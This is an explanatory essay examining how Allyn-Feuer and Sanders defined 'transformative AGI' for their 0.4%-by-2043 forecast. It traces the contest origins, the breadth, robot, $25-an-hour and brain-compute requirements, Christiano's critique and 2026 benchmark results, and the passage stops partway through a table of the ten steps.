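# How Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer define "transformative AGI" in their 2043 forecast

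## The essay contest that set the definition and the date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the whole range of mental work people do, unlike a program that only plays chess or translates. Forecasters rarely define it in quite the same way. Some would count a machine that reasons and converses as well as a clever person, whatever it costs to run, while others would wait until machines can take over most paid work. The second could arrive decades after the first, so a probability of "AGI by" some year means little unless readers know which definition the forecaster used.

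In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the probability of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. Their demanding definition requires AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at about human cost or less, and that is already in use at scale by the start of 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and was then running AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders had researched semiconductor physics at Stanford and advised chip companies, and was a research engineer at OpenAI, though he wrote in a personal capacity. Despite their low estimate for 2043, they expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the following twenty years and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

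To get their number they split the event into ten steps, all of which must happen, and multiplied ten probabilities together. The rule behind this is a standard identity, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(all ten) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step 10 | steps 1 to 9)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. This can differ a good deal from the step's unconditional probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think people would build chip factories and power plants much faster than they do today if the algorithms for AGI already existed, so they give that step a higher probability than they otherwise would. But they also expect a country that sees a rival invent AGI to become more likely to lash out, which lowers the chance of avoiding a derailment by war.

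The ten probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply run from 16% to 95%. Multiplying ten probabilities gives a much lower number even when each one is high. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%. They acknowledge that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds" and that it could mislead if the forecaster overlooks parallel routes to the same end or uses unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong. They believe they avoided both errors. Adding a requirement to the definition can lower the product but never raise it, so it matters a great deal who set the requirements. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not set most of them.

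### The question and its definition

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their paper in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) opened the contest on March 10, 2023, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, offering $225,000 in prizes for six essays that might change the funder's thinking. Entrants could choose one of two questions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the first, which was how likely AGI is to be developed by January 1, 2043. The other was how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably final) from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070.

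Open Philanthropy defined AGI in a footnote to that question, and qualified the definition with "something like". Developers must be able to train the AI "quickly and affordably", which rules out a system that needs decades of practice for each new skill. They must be able to train it to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks", which allows a few exceptions and includes work that matters to states as well as paid work. Finally, the AI must do these tasks at "roughly human cost or less", so a machine that matched a good engineer but cost fifty times the salary would not qualify.

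The cost requirement was therefore part of the contest question before Sanders and Allyn-Feuer began. They added a specific figure, $25 an hour, which had already appeared in an earlier contest.

The judges were an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy employees, whose own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. All of them thought it less likely than not, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe their disagreement with the panel as a narrow one about confidence. But their 0.4% estimate is about a twenty-fifth of the lowest judge's figure. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners out of 135 submissions, and their essay is not among them.

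### Where 2043 came from

Open Philanthropy inherited the date. On September 23, 2022, the Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had launched a much richer contest of the same sort. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, set out the beliefs behind the fund's AI grants and offered to pay people for changing them. One belief was a 20% chance that AGI would be developed by January 1, 2043; another was a 60% chance by January 1, 2100. An analysis that moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45% would earn $500,000. One that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders single out 10% and 3% in their abstract as levels that are hard to reach on their framework. That may be coincidence.)

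Beckstead and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 2043, but they most likely wanted a round number of years. Elsewhere in the announcement they wrote of AGI "in the next 20 years" as though that meant the same as by 2043, and January 1, 2043 is exactly twenty years after the New Year's Day that followed the launch.

The forecasting work around the contest doesn't point to 2043 either. Nick Beckstead cited an estimate of 8% by 2036 as a starting point. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* brought together several years of Open Philanthropy's research and gave probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100. Karnofsky's summary table does include 2043, as the early end of a range (2043 to 2065) in which one extrapolation of economic history implies explosive growth, but nothing in the prize announcement connects the contest's date to that range. The 20% was Beckstead's personal estimate, and he described a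 probability spread fairly smoothly over the years to 2100, about twice as dense at the start as at the end, with a long tail after that, which gives no natural cutoff year.

A reader of the announcement asked whether the Future Fund's timelines assumed there would be no major slowdowns, such as a war over AI or a strict policy, and Beckstead replied that the timelines were unconditional. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders devote several of the ten steps in their later paper to such events. Critics may dispute the paper's probabilities for these events, but the Future Fund's original question included them.

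FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and the prizes became very unlikely to be paid. On November 21, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a replacement with less money and different judges but the same "spirit and purpose", partly so that people who had started essays would not have wasted the effort. Schukraft expected entrants to find their drafts easy to adapt. Keeping the 2043 date helped with that, though it may not have been the reason for keeping it. In March, two days after the contest opened, Sanders asked under the post when it would open. By the deadline of May 31, 2023, the twenty-year horizon had shrunk to about nineteen years and seven months.

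The definition changed more than the date did. Beckstead and colleagues had asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. They would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered "a comparably profound transformation", economic or otherwise, even if the systems could not replace every worker. Open Philanthropy's wording set requirements for the AI's breadth and cost, which Beckstead and colleagues had used only to gauge the size of the transformation.

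### "Developed", read as "deployed at scale"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added a substantial requirement to the terms they inherited. They took "developed by 2043" to mean that the systems must exist and be at work in large numbers by then, so technology that merely "leads suggestively in that direction" would not count. An aircraft maker, by comparison, has developed a new airliner once it flies and can be sold at its price, well before airlines have bought a thousand of them. The requirement for large numbers helps to explain why the mass production of chips and electric power is among the ten steps.

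Sanders and Allyn-Feuer defend their definition by considering what worried the judges. Open Philanthropy had said that its underlying interest was existential risk, and they think the scenarios for such a risk usually fall into two groups.

In one group, a superintelligence carries out a single act, such as releasing a virus or a swarm of tiny robots that kills everyone. The contest's definition doesn't address this kind of danger. Designing such a weapon is not an economically useful task, its cost hardly matters because it need happen only once, and the machine that does it could be useless at everything else. In the other group, AI does ordinary work in enormous quantities, as machines displace human labour, gradually take over running things, or keep people in a state of empty pleasure. Whether these dangers arise depends on cost and breadth, because nobody hands the economy to machines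 that cost more than people or can do only a few jobs. Since Open Philanthropy had written cost and breadth into its definition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders infer that the judges had this second group in mind. Dangers of this kind require AI to be doing work on that scale by the contest's date.

This interpretation is somewhat plausible because it explains the purpose of the cost clause, which would be hard to explain if the only worry were a lone superintelligence. The wording of the older contest also gives it some support, since AI could hardly "power" a profound transformation if it were used only in a laboratory.

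The cost clause is poor evidence, though, that the judges had ruled out a single catastrophic act. The definition concerns what AI can be trained to do and at what price, and it sets no condition on how many copies are running. The clause may simply follow the previous contest, which used cheap substitutes for human labour to convey how large a change it meant. That contest expressly included the strike scenario. Beckstead and colleagues stated that causing human extinction "automatically counts" as meeting their definition, even if economic output never rose. Open Philanthropy did not repeat that sentence and may have meant something different.

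The footnote itself is more direct evidence against the strict reading. Right after the definition, Open Philanthropy called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely", said its real concern was the potential existential threat from advanced AI, and welcomed entries built around "related concepts", naming transformative AI, human-level AI and PASTA. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote this passage in full. They were entitled to use the main definition as written, and they did so openly, coining a separate term so that nobody would mistake their target for AGI in a looser sense. But they were not obliged to use it, and choosing any of the three alternatives would have led to a different forecast.

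Karnofsky describes transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Any mix of abilities and prices qualifies if it changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The paper's "transformative AGI" is much stricter, despite the similar name. Human-level AI is AI that matches people across the range of their abilities, regardless of whether it is cheaper than a person or how many of the machines exist.

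Of the three, PASTA poses the biggest problem for Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's argument. PASTA, or Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, is Karnofsky's name for AI, whether one system or many working together, that can do everything humans now do to advance science and technology. It could be dangerous because it might produce new weapons, or better AI, faster than anyone could respond. This scenario fits neither of Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's two groups. The AI would do a great deal of work, so running costs would matter to some extent, but it would not have to be good at nursing or plumbing, and it could finish the work before AI had taken over most of the economy.

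PASTA is a high bar because it requires the full automation of research. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky called this requirement the weakest part of the case, since an AI that managed only 99% of research might not bring the same acceleration. But PASTA is still a lower bar than doing nearly all valuable work of every kind. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky noted that the probabilities in the summary table were for AI at least as capable as PASTA, so they should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA itself. By the same logic, an entrant who agreed with everything in the Allyn-Feuer and Sanders paper about chips, algorithms and wars, but forecast PASTA instead, should have arrived at a higher probability.

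## Which work the AI must do: nearly all of it, including physical work

The contest asked about AI that can do "nearly all" valuable tasks, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take the phrase almost literally. Valuable work includes cooking, bricklaying, nursing and repairing lorries, so an AI that excels at computer work but can't do physical work would not qualify. Neither would one that took over only a large share of human work, since they write that "even half would not count."

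Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give examples of achievements that would have looked astonishing in 2023 but would still not count as transformative AGI. Self-driving technology that puts professional drivers out of work fails on breadth, even if it is cheap and used on every road, because driving is only one kind of work. A human-level agent (an AI that carries out long tasks by itself) fails on cost if it is too expensive to run. Robots that can do manual work but cost more than the low-paid people who do it now fail on both cost and breadth. Low-paid manual jobs make up a good part of the world's work, so a machine that can compete only where wages are high can't do nearly all of the world's work at human cost. The abstract mentions two more general cases that fall short, "expensive superhuman AGI" and "cheap but uneven AGI".

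Unevenness matters because the work AI can't do limits the gains from the work it can. If AI does a fraction f of a job instantly and for free, and people still have to do the rest, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). Automating half the job doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Sanders has made the same point about a laboratory of 400 people. If AI did half their work, they could do the work of 800, which he thinks would be great but not path-breaking. The laboratory would also buy much more of whatever had become cheap, but he expects diminishing returns from this because the hard-to-automate parts would slow everything else down.

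Critics of the paper reply that there will always be some task AI can't do, and that this is a poor guide to its effect on the world. Humans can't do plenty of tasks either, and human economies still grow. These critics think a forecaster should look at AI's total economic effect instead of the tasks it can't do. That seems right if the question is when AI will transform the world. Sanders more or less accepts this, since he says he and Allyn-Feuer would have given a higher probability to AI that merely doubled world output, but the contest question was about tasks.

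### Computer work in late 2026

The evidence on breadth is much better than in 2023, at least for work people do on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark launched in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

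The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise came from better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in stages. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. It was still well short of "nearly all", and below even half, which would not meet the definition either. At this pace, though, freelance computer projects seem unlikely to be what keeps AI below the bar in 2043.

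The research group Epoch AI tested six models on work closer to an ordinary office job, giving them 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the results by the standards they expect of human work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

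A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder to rely on them to check their own work.

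The model averaged 82% but completed no task to standard, which fits at least the "uneven" part of "cheap but uneven AGI". The model does most of each task, and a person still has to finish it. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and Epoch's staff probably set a higher standard than many employers would.

The model's failures matter more here than its price. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 office tasks. The older Claude Fable 5 came first, but it fully solved only 3% of them, at over $31 a task. A person paid $25 an hour would have to finish a task in under about 75 minutes to be cheaper, so $31 is not an absurd price for a serious piece of work. But an employer who paid for every attempt and could use only the complete successes would spend about $1,000 on each success.

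Neither the Remote Labor Index nor Epoch's test includes any physical work, and some current definitions of AGI leave it out too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He notes that this leaves out a lot of human work, including dealing with the physical world and with other people, as well as most actual jobs. A model could fully meet Mollick's definition and still be far from transformative AGI.

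### A worker who exists only in the cloud

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend the physical requirement with a thought experiment about an AI that matches a human worker and costs $25 an hour. Anyone can rent it over the internet, but it has no body. They think such an AI would change the world less than one might expect.

The case for requiring physical work is that, for an employer, renting an AI that can't do it would be much like hiring a capable remote worker. Employers can already hire remote workers, in many countries for less than $25 an hour. A bigger supply of them would help with accounts, software and design, but they could only advise the people who put up buildings or look after patients.

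But the comparison with remote workers leaves out some large differences. Once a company had trained an AI, it could run ten thousand copies of it, which it can't do with its best engineer. The copies could work through the night, share what they learned, and start or stop at a moment's notice. Working through the night wouldn't make an hour of work cheaper, but a project would finish in fewer weeks. Sanders concedes that human-level AI at human cost would matter more than the same number of extra people, because developers could improve and copy it rapidly.

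Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think cloud-only AI would be transformative enough to set the probability of the robot step to 100%. That raises the joint odds only from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Readers who do this are using a looser definition than the contest's, which includes physical tasks whatever the effect of a cloud-only AI would be. Their definition is closer to what Open Philanthropy called transformative AI.

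### Forty million robots a year

The robot step, "We invent and scale cheap, quality robots", gets 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders work out what it would take from the price of an hour's work. Of the $25 an hour, they allow $10 for the robot's body. If a body lasts 20,000 working hours, it can cost at most

20,000 hours × $10 per hour = $200,000

That lifetime equals about ten years of full-time human work, or a little over two years of running day and night. The remaining $15 an hour has to cover everything else, including computation.

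They then ask how many robots the world would need. To supply 800 billion hours of work a year, with each new robot adding 20,000 hours over its life, factories would have to make

800 billion ÷ 20,000 = 40 million robots a year

and keep making them, because the old ones wear out. At the highest allowable price this would cost $8 trillion a year. The number of machines is large but not unheard of, since the world's vehicle makers turn out roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year. The robot industry is far smaller. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 in *World Robotics 2025*, and most of those were arms fixed in place on factory floors. Forty million is about 74 times as many.

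Price looks like the easier half of the problem. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree launched its G1 humanoid robot in 2024 at a starting price of $16,000, less than a tenth of the $200,000 limit, which leaves a good deal of room for stronger motors, better hands and repairs. But the G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall, and its low price doesn't show that a robot can withstand 20,000 hours of building work or lift a patient safely.

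Sanders thinks robot bodies would be an obstacle even if human-level AI already existed. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent senses. His best evidence is how rare remotely operated robots are. He says many people around the world would gladly steer a robot for $1 an hour, and they would supply all the general intelligence it lacks. If today's robot bodies were good enough, employers should already be hiring these people in large numbers.

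This argument is clever because it removes AI from the problem, but the lack of remote-controlled robots might come partly from the link between operator and machine, rather than entirely from the robot's body. A remote operator works with a delay, feels little or nothing through the robot's fingers, and may need weeks to get used to the controls. An AI running on the robot itself would avoid the delay and could practise for thousands of hours in simulation.

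Critics also doubt that anyone can estimate the robot step separately from the quality of the AI. A very capable AI could do useful work with a clumsy body, while a weaker one would need a better body than any on sale. The 60% estimate is conditional on the earlier steps, which include AI that can learn nearly any human task. It should therefore already account for some of this, but it is hard to tell how much from a single number.

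### A tenth of the world's work

Besides robots, the world would need chips to run the AI and electricity to power them, which the next step covers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define deployment "at scale" here as about 10% of the world's work, or roughly one trillion hours a year. If about four billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, the total is eight trillion hours, and a tenth of that is 800 billion, close to their figure. They give this step a 46% probability.

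A trillion hours of work a year would take about 114 million AIs running day and night, each working at one person's pace. The number of chips needed depends almost entirely on how efficient the AI is, from 114 million at one chip per AI to 114 billion at a thousand chips per AI. So the chips-and-power step depends heavily on the running-cost step, and its 46% assumes that the AI is already cheap enough to meet the $25 bar.

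A count of AIs alone can make the threshold look closer than it is. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, but that is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models. For most of the work that people do, an hour from such an agent is worth much less than an hour from a person, so the two billion can't be compared directly with the 114 million.

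The growth in hardware is more informative. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, additions grow tenfold in two and a half years. This can't be expected to last until 2043, when additions would be about two million times as large as now. But a few more years of it would bring much of the construction that the step requires, before transformative AGI exists to pay for it.

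The definition is odd in that AI must be able to do nearly all human tasks but needs to do only 10% of the work. If AI did half of all human work but couldn't do the other half at any price, it wouldn't count as transformative AGI. AI that could do almost anything but had so far taken over only a tenth of the work would count, even though AI does five times as much work in the first case. The paper's summary adds to the confusion by describing AGI as doing "most human work".

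The combination makes some sense because an AI that can do nearly all work, and already does a tenth of it cheaply, will probably go on to do much more, while one that can do only half may never get further. The 10% threshold also makes the definition easier to meet, since doing most of the world's work by 2043 would take several times as many chips and power plants.

But the same leniency weakens the case for needing 40 million robots a year. Those robots would supply 800 billion of the trillion hours that count as deployment at scale, and the definition doesn't require so much of the first trillion to be physical work. AI could reach the total mainly through computer work, with a few million robots in kitchens, hospitals and building sites to show that it can do the rest as cheaply as people. On that reading, the robots must still be good and cheap, but far fewer factories are needed by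 the deadline, so the 60% estimate looks somewhat low.

### Whether automated research would come first

The most important objection to the breadth clause is that AI could automate research before it automates physical work. Such AI, like Karnofsky's PASTA, could improve AI itself and then design better chips and robots, and the automation of physical work would follow soon afterwards. Critics therefore think the difficulty of physical work is a poor reason for a low forecast, because the harder it is to automate directly, the more likely it is that research will be automated first and used to solve the problem.

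Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they expect early AGI to be expensive, so at first it would add little to what human researchers already do for the same money. They also doubt that a shortage of intelligence limits research. Sanders points out that millions of clever people don't work on AI, and that the laboratories could hire many of them but choose not to spend the money. Even if thinking became free, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and factories would still take years to build, however good the designs are.

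The point about brains is the weakest of the three. A laboratory that declines to hire a thousand more average researchers might still want a thousand copies of its best one, particularly if they needed no training or management. Sanders admits that he finds this part of his argument hard to quantify, and he agrees with his critics that the speed at which AI improves itself is probably their biggest disagreement. He finds it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. But he grants that an AI might take the critics' route, becoming excellent first at AI research, then at many other tasks, and then applying that understanding to swimming lessons without any child drowning.

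Epoch's test gives Sanders and Allyn-Feuer some support, since even the best models of November 2026 were weak at the parts of research that need new ideas and judgement. But the test only shows how models performed at one point in time, and the leading score had risen from 65% to 82% within about a month.

The reply about factories is stronger, because it applies even if the critics are right about research. Suppose automated research produces an excellent robot design and manufacturers start from today's output of about half a million machines a year. If they double production every year, which would be extraordinary for heavy machinery, they need a little over six years to reach 40 million. The design would have to be ready by about the end of 2036. If a few million robots a year are enough, manufacturers need only about three years, and they would not need the design until late 2039.

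## What the AI may cost: $25 an hour

The AI that runs the robots also has to be affordable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turned the contest's "roughly human cost or less" into a limit of $25 for work that would take a person an hour, the same figure Beckstead and colleagues had used.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deliberately set a generous limit. With a lower one, AI that could do everything might exceed it by a few dollars, and they would win the argument on a technicality. They also wanted to allow for economic growth, since wages should be higher by 2043. If pay grows by 2% a year, someone who earns about $17 an hour now will earn $25 in twenty years, and at 3%, someone who earns about $14 will.

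Sanders and Allyn-Feuer estimate that 90% of the world's workers earn less than $25 an hour. For most jobs, the limit is therefore looser than a test that compares the AI's cost with the cost of human labor in that job. An AI tailor at $20 an hour would pass, although no factory owner would use it to replace people who earn $2. For well-paid work the limit is stricter, and an AI surgeon at $60 an hour would fail even where human surgeons cost $200. The limit is also hard to reconcile with one of the paper's own examples of AI that falls short, robots that cost more than the low-paid people who do manual work now. Those robots could cost $20 an hour and still be within the limit.

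The $25 has to cover inference (running the trained AI), a share of the cost of training it and, for physical work, $10 for the robot's body. Training may add little per hour, because developers can spread its cost over many hours of work. Sanders has mentioned a range of 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations for training an early AGI. The paper's figures imply that a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second cost about $2.50 an hour in 2023, so training at the low end of that range would have cost about $2 trillion. Spread over the trillion hours of work a year that count as deployment at scale, that adds $2 an hour if the AI is used for one year, and less if it is used for longer. At the high end, training would cost 100,000 times as much, and the AI could meet the $25 limit only if computation became far cheaper.

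### Pricing a brain by the hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start their estimate of the running cost from the human brain. They think a computer would need 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) to match the brain's useful computation. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so that works out to one to ten million operations per second for each synapse. Part of their evidence comes from research on how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single nerve cell closely.

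On 2023 chips, the lower figure works out at

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

100,000 chips × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour

and the higher figure at $2.5 million an hour. Bringing $2.5 million down to $25 takes a gain of five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Part of the gain could come from AI that needs less computation than a brain, and part from cheaper chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat both as uncertain.

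Sanders and Allyn-Feuer divide the AI's possible computing needs into ten bins, each ten times larger than the one below, and give each bin a 10% probability. The bins range from a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation to 100,000 times as much, so half of the probability goes to AI that is less efficient than a brain. Sanders defends this by saying that the forecast is about AGI built by 2043, and he expects early AGIs to be "horribly inefficient by later standards". Beckstead and colleagues included a similar guess about the hardware needed to develop AGI. Beckstead spread his probability evenly, by order of magnitude, from the computation a brain uses to a few orders of magnitude less than evolution used.

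Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 2% chance that the price of computation will not improve by 2043, a 50% chance that it will improve tenfold, 40% a hundredfold, 6% a thousandfold and 2% ten-thousandfold. A tenfold gain in twenty years means that chips double in value for money about every six years, and a hundredfold gain means they double about every three. One critic observed that a hundredfold gain is close to what the existing trend would produce, so the forecast leans towards a slowdown.

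The AI meets the $25 limit whenever the two gains multiply to at least 100,000. If chips improve tenfold, only the lowest of the ten bins qualifies. If they improve a hundredfold, the lowest two do. Multiplying the probability of each chip improvement by the share of bins that qualify, and adding up the results, gives the probability of the whole step:

| Chips improve by | Probability | Bins under $25 | Adds | Bins under $250 | Adds |
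|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2% | 0 of 10 | 0.0% | 1 of 10 | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 50% | 1 of 10 | 5.0% | 2 of 10 | 10.0% |
| 100 times | 40% | 2 of 10 | 8.0% | 3 of 10 | 12.0% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | 3 of 10 | 1.8% | 4 of 10 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 times | 2% | 4 of 10 | 0.8% | 5 of 10 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | | | **15.6%** | | **25.6%** |

The paper rounds the 15.6% to 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not publish the calculation for $250 an hour, but it follows from their two distributions. Raising the limit tenfold raises this step's probability only to about 26%, and the joint probability from 0.4% to about 0.6% if the other nine steps stay the same. Those steps might change slightly, because a higher limit would leave more money for robot bodies, but AIs that use more chips would also need more chip factories and power plants.

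The bins are also too wide to separate $25 an hour from $15, the amount left after paying for a robot's body, so the exact price hardly matters.

The brain estimate matters much more than the price limit. Lowering the estimate tenfold has the same effect as raising the limit tenfold, but critics think the estimate could be too high by a factor of a thousand or more, while it is hard to argue for a limit far above $250 an hour. Sanders says that lowering the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the step's probability. Lowering it a thousandfold would raise that probability to about 46% and the joint odds to about 1.1%.

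### Whether AI needs that much computation

Sanders posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied with a long critical comment. Christiano was most sceptical of the cost estimate. If neurons do as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose, replicating the part of the human brain that handles vision should take millions of times more computing power than any AI had ever used. Yet AI already matched people on many visual tasks that researchers can measure. He also thought walking robots moved more competently than small animals while using about one operation for each synapse in the animal's brain, where the paper's estimate allows millions.

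Christiano's sharpest example was driving. Suppose a whole brain takes 10²⁰ FLOPS and AI turns out a thousand times more efficient, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider only 20% likely. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, a self-driving car would then need 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Christiano believed existing cars ran on about 10¹⁴, a hundredth of that. He argued that, on the paper's numbers, it should be a shock if such cars could work at all, so Sanders and Allyn-Feuer could hardly treat the cars' slow progress as evidence that AGI is far off.

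Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer do not assume AI must simulate neurons precisely or use as much computation as a brain. AI already beats people easily at some tasks, and their ten bins allow for AI far more efficient than a brain. For driving, he would start with 1% of a brain and widen the range by four orders of magnitude each way, to between 10¹⁴ and 10²³ FLOPS. Cars that drove on 10¹⁴ would then be surprising but not shocking. He added that the cars had taken more than a decade to get that far and, in 2023, still had trouble with heavy snow, unmapped routes and unusual events such as a firefighter waving them past a burning car. People handle these because they generalise from few examples, and he thought this ability might well require orders of magnitude more computation.

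Christiano also tried a check from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, a minimum called the Landauer limit. If every operation erases at least 16 bits, then 10²⁰ operations a second need at least 5 watts, which he put at nearly half of the brain's power, so the brain would have to be a remarkably efficient computer. The paper's upper figure, 10²¹, would need about 50 watts, more than a brain uses. Sanders, who had studied the limit for his doctorate, answered that a multiplication doesn't have to erase 16 bits, since a computer can keep one of the two inputs along with the product. If he is right, the check doesn't rule out either figure.

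Christiano conceded that part of his first comment was unfair, because the paper does consider AI that is much more efficient than a brain. But his objection still applies, because the paper bases the positions of its ten bins on its brain estimate. On 2023 chips, an AI in even the lowest bin would cost $25 to $250 an hour. If the brain estimate is a million times too high, the bins don't go low enough, because they extend down only four orders of magnitude.

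Christiano himself suggested what may be the best defence of the high estimate when he asked whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had the "worst-case profession" in mind. Their definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable tasks, so the most demanding of those tasks determine how much computation it needs. Vision might need little computation while the work of a surgeon or a chief executive still needed a lot. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat, for instance because a smaller network might imitate a neuron just as well.

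### What AI work costs now

Generating text alone already costs far less than the limit of $25 an hour. Anthropic charged $15 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. At that price, $25 bought about 1.7 million tokens, enough for a dozen novels. But an agent working on a long task also has to read files, use tools and correct its mistakes, so the cost of a finished task is a better measure.

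METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used one of METR's charts to work out what software agents cost per hour of human work they replace. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

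The cost rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of around 45 minutes but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as models took on longer tasks, which would mean AI becomes affordable some time after it becomes capable. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

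METR's data on individual runs give much lower costs than Ord's estimate. Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its limit by the length of a task at that limit. That budget also covers the model's occasional successes on much longer tasks, so his method overstates the cost of an hour of ordinary work. When GPT-5 completed a task of one to two hours, the run typically cost $1.29. For recent leading models, completed tasks near their limit typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and that share had not risen as the models improved. Even when only successes costing at most 1/32 of the human cost were counted, the length of task the models could complete kept doubling about every three months.

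These lower figures seem a better guide to the cost of a successful task, though models probably succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks. If an agent fails half the time and each failure costs as much as a success, the cost of useful work doubles. GPT-5's $13 an hour then becomes $26, just over the $25 limit. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60, which doubles to about $7. An employer would also have to pay someone to find the failures, unless the task came with an automatic test.

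At 2023 chip prices, $3.60 an hour pays for about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS. That is roughly a seventy-thousandth of the lower brain estimate and falls below the lowest of the ten bins. Even Ord's $120 an hour for GPT-5 falls in the lowest bin, and his $350 for o3 falls in the second lowest. The comparison is rough, because AI companies add a margin to their costs and newer chips do more for the same money. Still, Christiano's objection looks right for software work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the two lowest bins a combined probability of only 20%. If AI for all other work also belonged in those bins, with equal odds for each, the probability of the cost step in their table would rise from 16% to about 73%, and the joint odds would be about 1.8%.

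Software may be an unusually cheap case, though. An agent can do an hour's worth of programming in a few minutes, so it uses its chips only briefly. A robot nurse has to watch, listen and keep its balance for the whole hour, and it can't hurry the patient. At 2023 prices, the $15 an hour left after paying for the robot's body would rent six chips.

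## How the definition and the deadline produce a figure below 1%

The 16% for cost is the lowest of the ten probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply together. Here are all ten, with the requirement behind each and the product so far:

| Step | Probability | Requirement behind it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Breadth | 60% |
| 2. AI learns faster than people | 40% | Quick training, and the date | 24% |
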